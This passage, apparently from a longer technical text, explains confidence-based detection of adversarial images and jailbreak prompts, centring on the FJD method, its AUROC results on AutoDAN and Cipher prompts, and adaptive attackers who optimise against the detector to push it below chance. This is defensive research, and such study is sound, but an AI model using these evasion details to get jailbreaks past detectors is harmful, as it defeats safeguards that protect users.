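Hein and colleagues tested confidence only at T = 1. Using another temperature might change how some attack images rank if the attacker ignored temperature, because an image can have a confidence near 1 at T = 1 with modest logit gaps. But confidence, entropy and their sum are smooth functions of the logits at any temperature, so an attacker who knows which score the detector uses can optimize images against that score directly. SIRC, which adds information from the features, would not help when the softmax confidence is very close to 1, because the features then have almost no effect on its score.

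Measuring disagreement between networks may help, since an image that misleads one network may not mislead several others in the same way. Ulmer and Cinà take two such measures, mutual information and the variance across networks, from Smith and Gal (2018). Ulmer and Cinà's theorem gives reason for caution about relying on either measure for inputs far from the training data, but it does not cover small changes to ordinary images.

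### Jailbreak prompts and the first token

Researchers report that softmax confidence at a chosen temperature does help detect one kind of deliberate input, the jailbreak prompt, which is worded to make a language model give a harmful answer that its safety training should have prevented. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one from a softmax over its vocabulary. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, noticed that models often begin their answers to jailbreak prompts with less confidence than their answers to harmless ones.

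Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD) puts a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", in front of the user's prompt. It then computes the softmax confidence of the answer's first token at a chosen temperature and flags the prompt if the confidence is below a threshold. The model computes the logits anyway, so FJD adds very little running time. On a set of harmless prompts, the total rose from 394 to 396 seconds.

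Chen and colleagues suggest that jailbreak prompts create a conflict between following the request and following safety training, and that the added instruction raises the model's confidence in the first token mainly for harmless prompts. Some models are almost certain of the first token for both kinds of prompt, and a temperature above 1 spreads these confidences out. It can also reverse the order of two prompts, for the same reason that it reversed inputs A and B. Chen and colleagues observe that the logits of the other tokens tend to be more even after a jailbreak prompt, in which case a higher temperature lowers the confidence more.

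They tested the two parts separately on two published families of jailbreak prompts, AutoDAN and Cipher. The table gives AUROC for models with seven billion parameters:

| Prompts | Model | Confidence alone | With temperature | With instruction | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | Llama 2 | 87.4% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna | 16.2% | 17.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% |
| AutoDAN | Guanaco | 65.9% | 70.8% | 84.5% | 89.5% |
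| Cipher | Llama 2 | 92.1% | 96.4% | 96.8% | 99.0% |
| Cipher | Vicuna | 64.0% | 79.7% | 85.7% | 86.3% |
| Cipher | Guanaco | 48.3% | 49.1% | 81.7% | 83.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the instruction, which adds about 25 points on average. Temperature adds an average of about five points without the instruction and two with it, although Chen and colleagues state that its effect is more obvious with the instruction. The five-point average depends heavily on one case, Vicuna with Cipher prompts.

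The 16.2% result shows that the raw signal is unreliable. Vicuna was usually more confident after an AutoDAN prompt than after a harmless one, and temperature scaling alone barely changed that. With both parts of FJD, AUROC ranged from 74.7% to 99.1% over six models and four groups of prompts. FJD beat three other detectors in nearly every test. One exception was the larger Guanaco model on AutoDAN prompts, where a detector that measures the predictability of the prompt's text did better.

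Chen and colleagues used training data to choose a temperature from values up to 2, far below ODIN's 1,000. The tuning needs examples of jailbreak prompts, much as ODIN's needed anomalous images. The harmless prompts came from three general collections. Unusual but harmless requests would be a harder test, because they might also lower a model's confidence in its first word. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and Chen and colleagues say the effect on confidence varies between models and versions.

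Chen and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector. AUROC fell to 47.6%, slightly below chance, when the attacker had full access to both Vicuna and FJD. AUROC was about 89% to 90% when the attacker prepared the prompts on another model. The jailbreak prompts in the main tests were designed to get a harmful answer, and the detector caught many of them because they also lowered the model's confidence. If an attacker also optimises against the confidence score, the detector can fail as it does on adversarial images. Chen and colleagues propose keeping the detector secret, which protects it only until an attacker finds out or guesses how it works.
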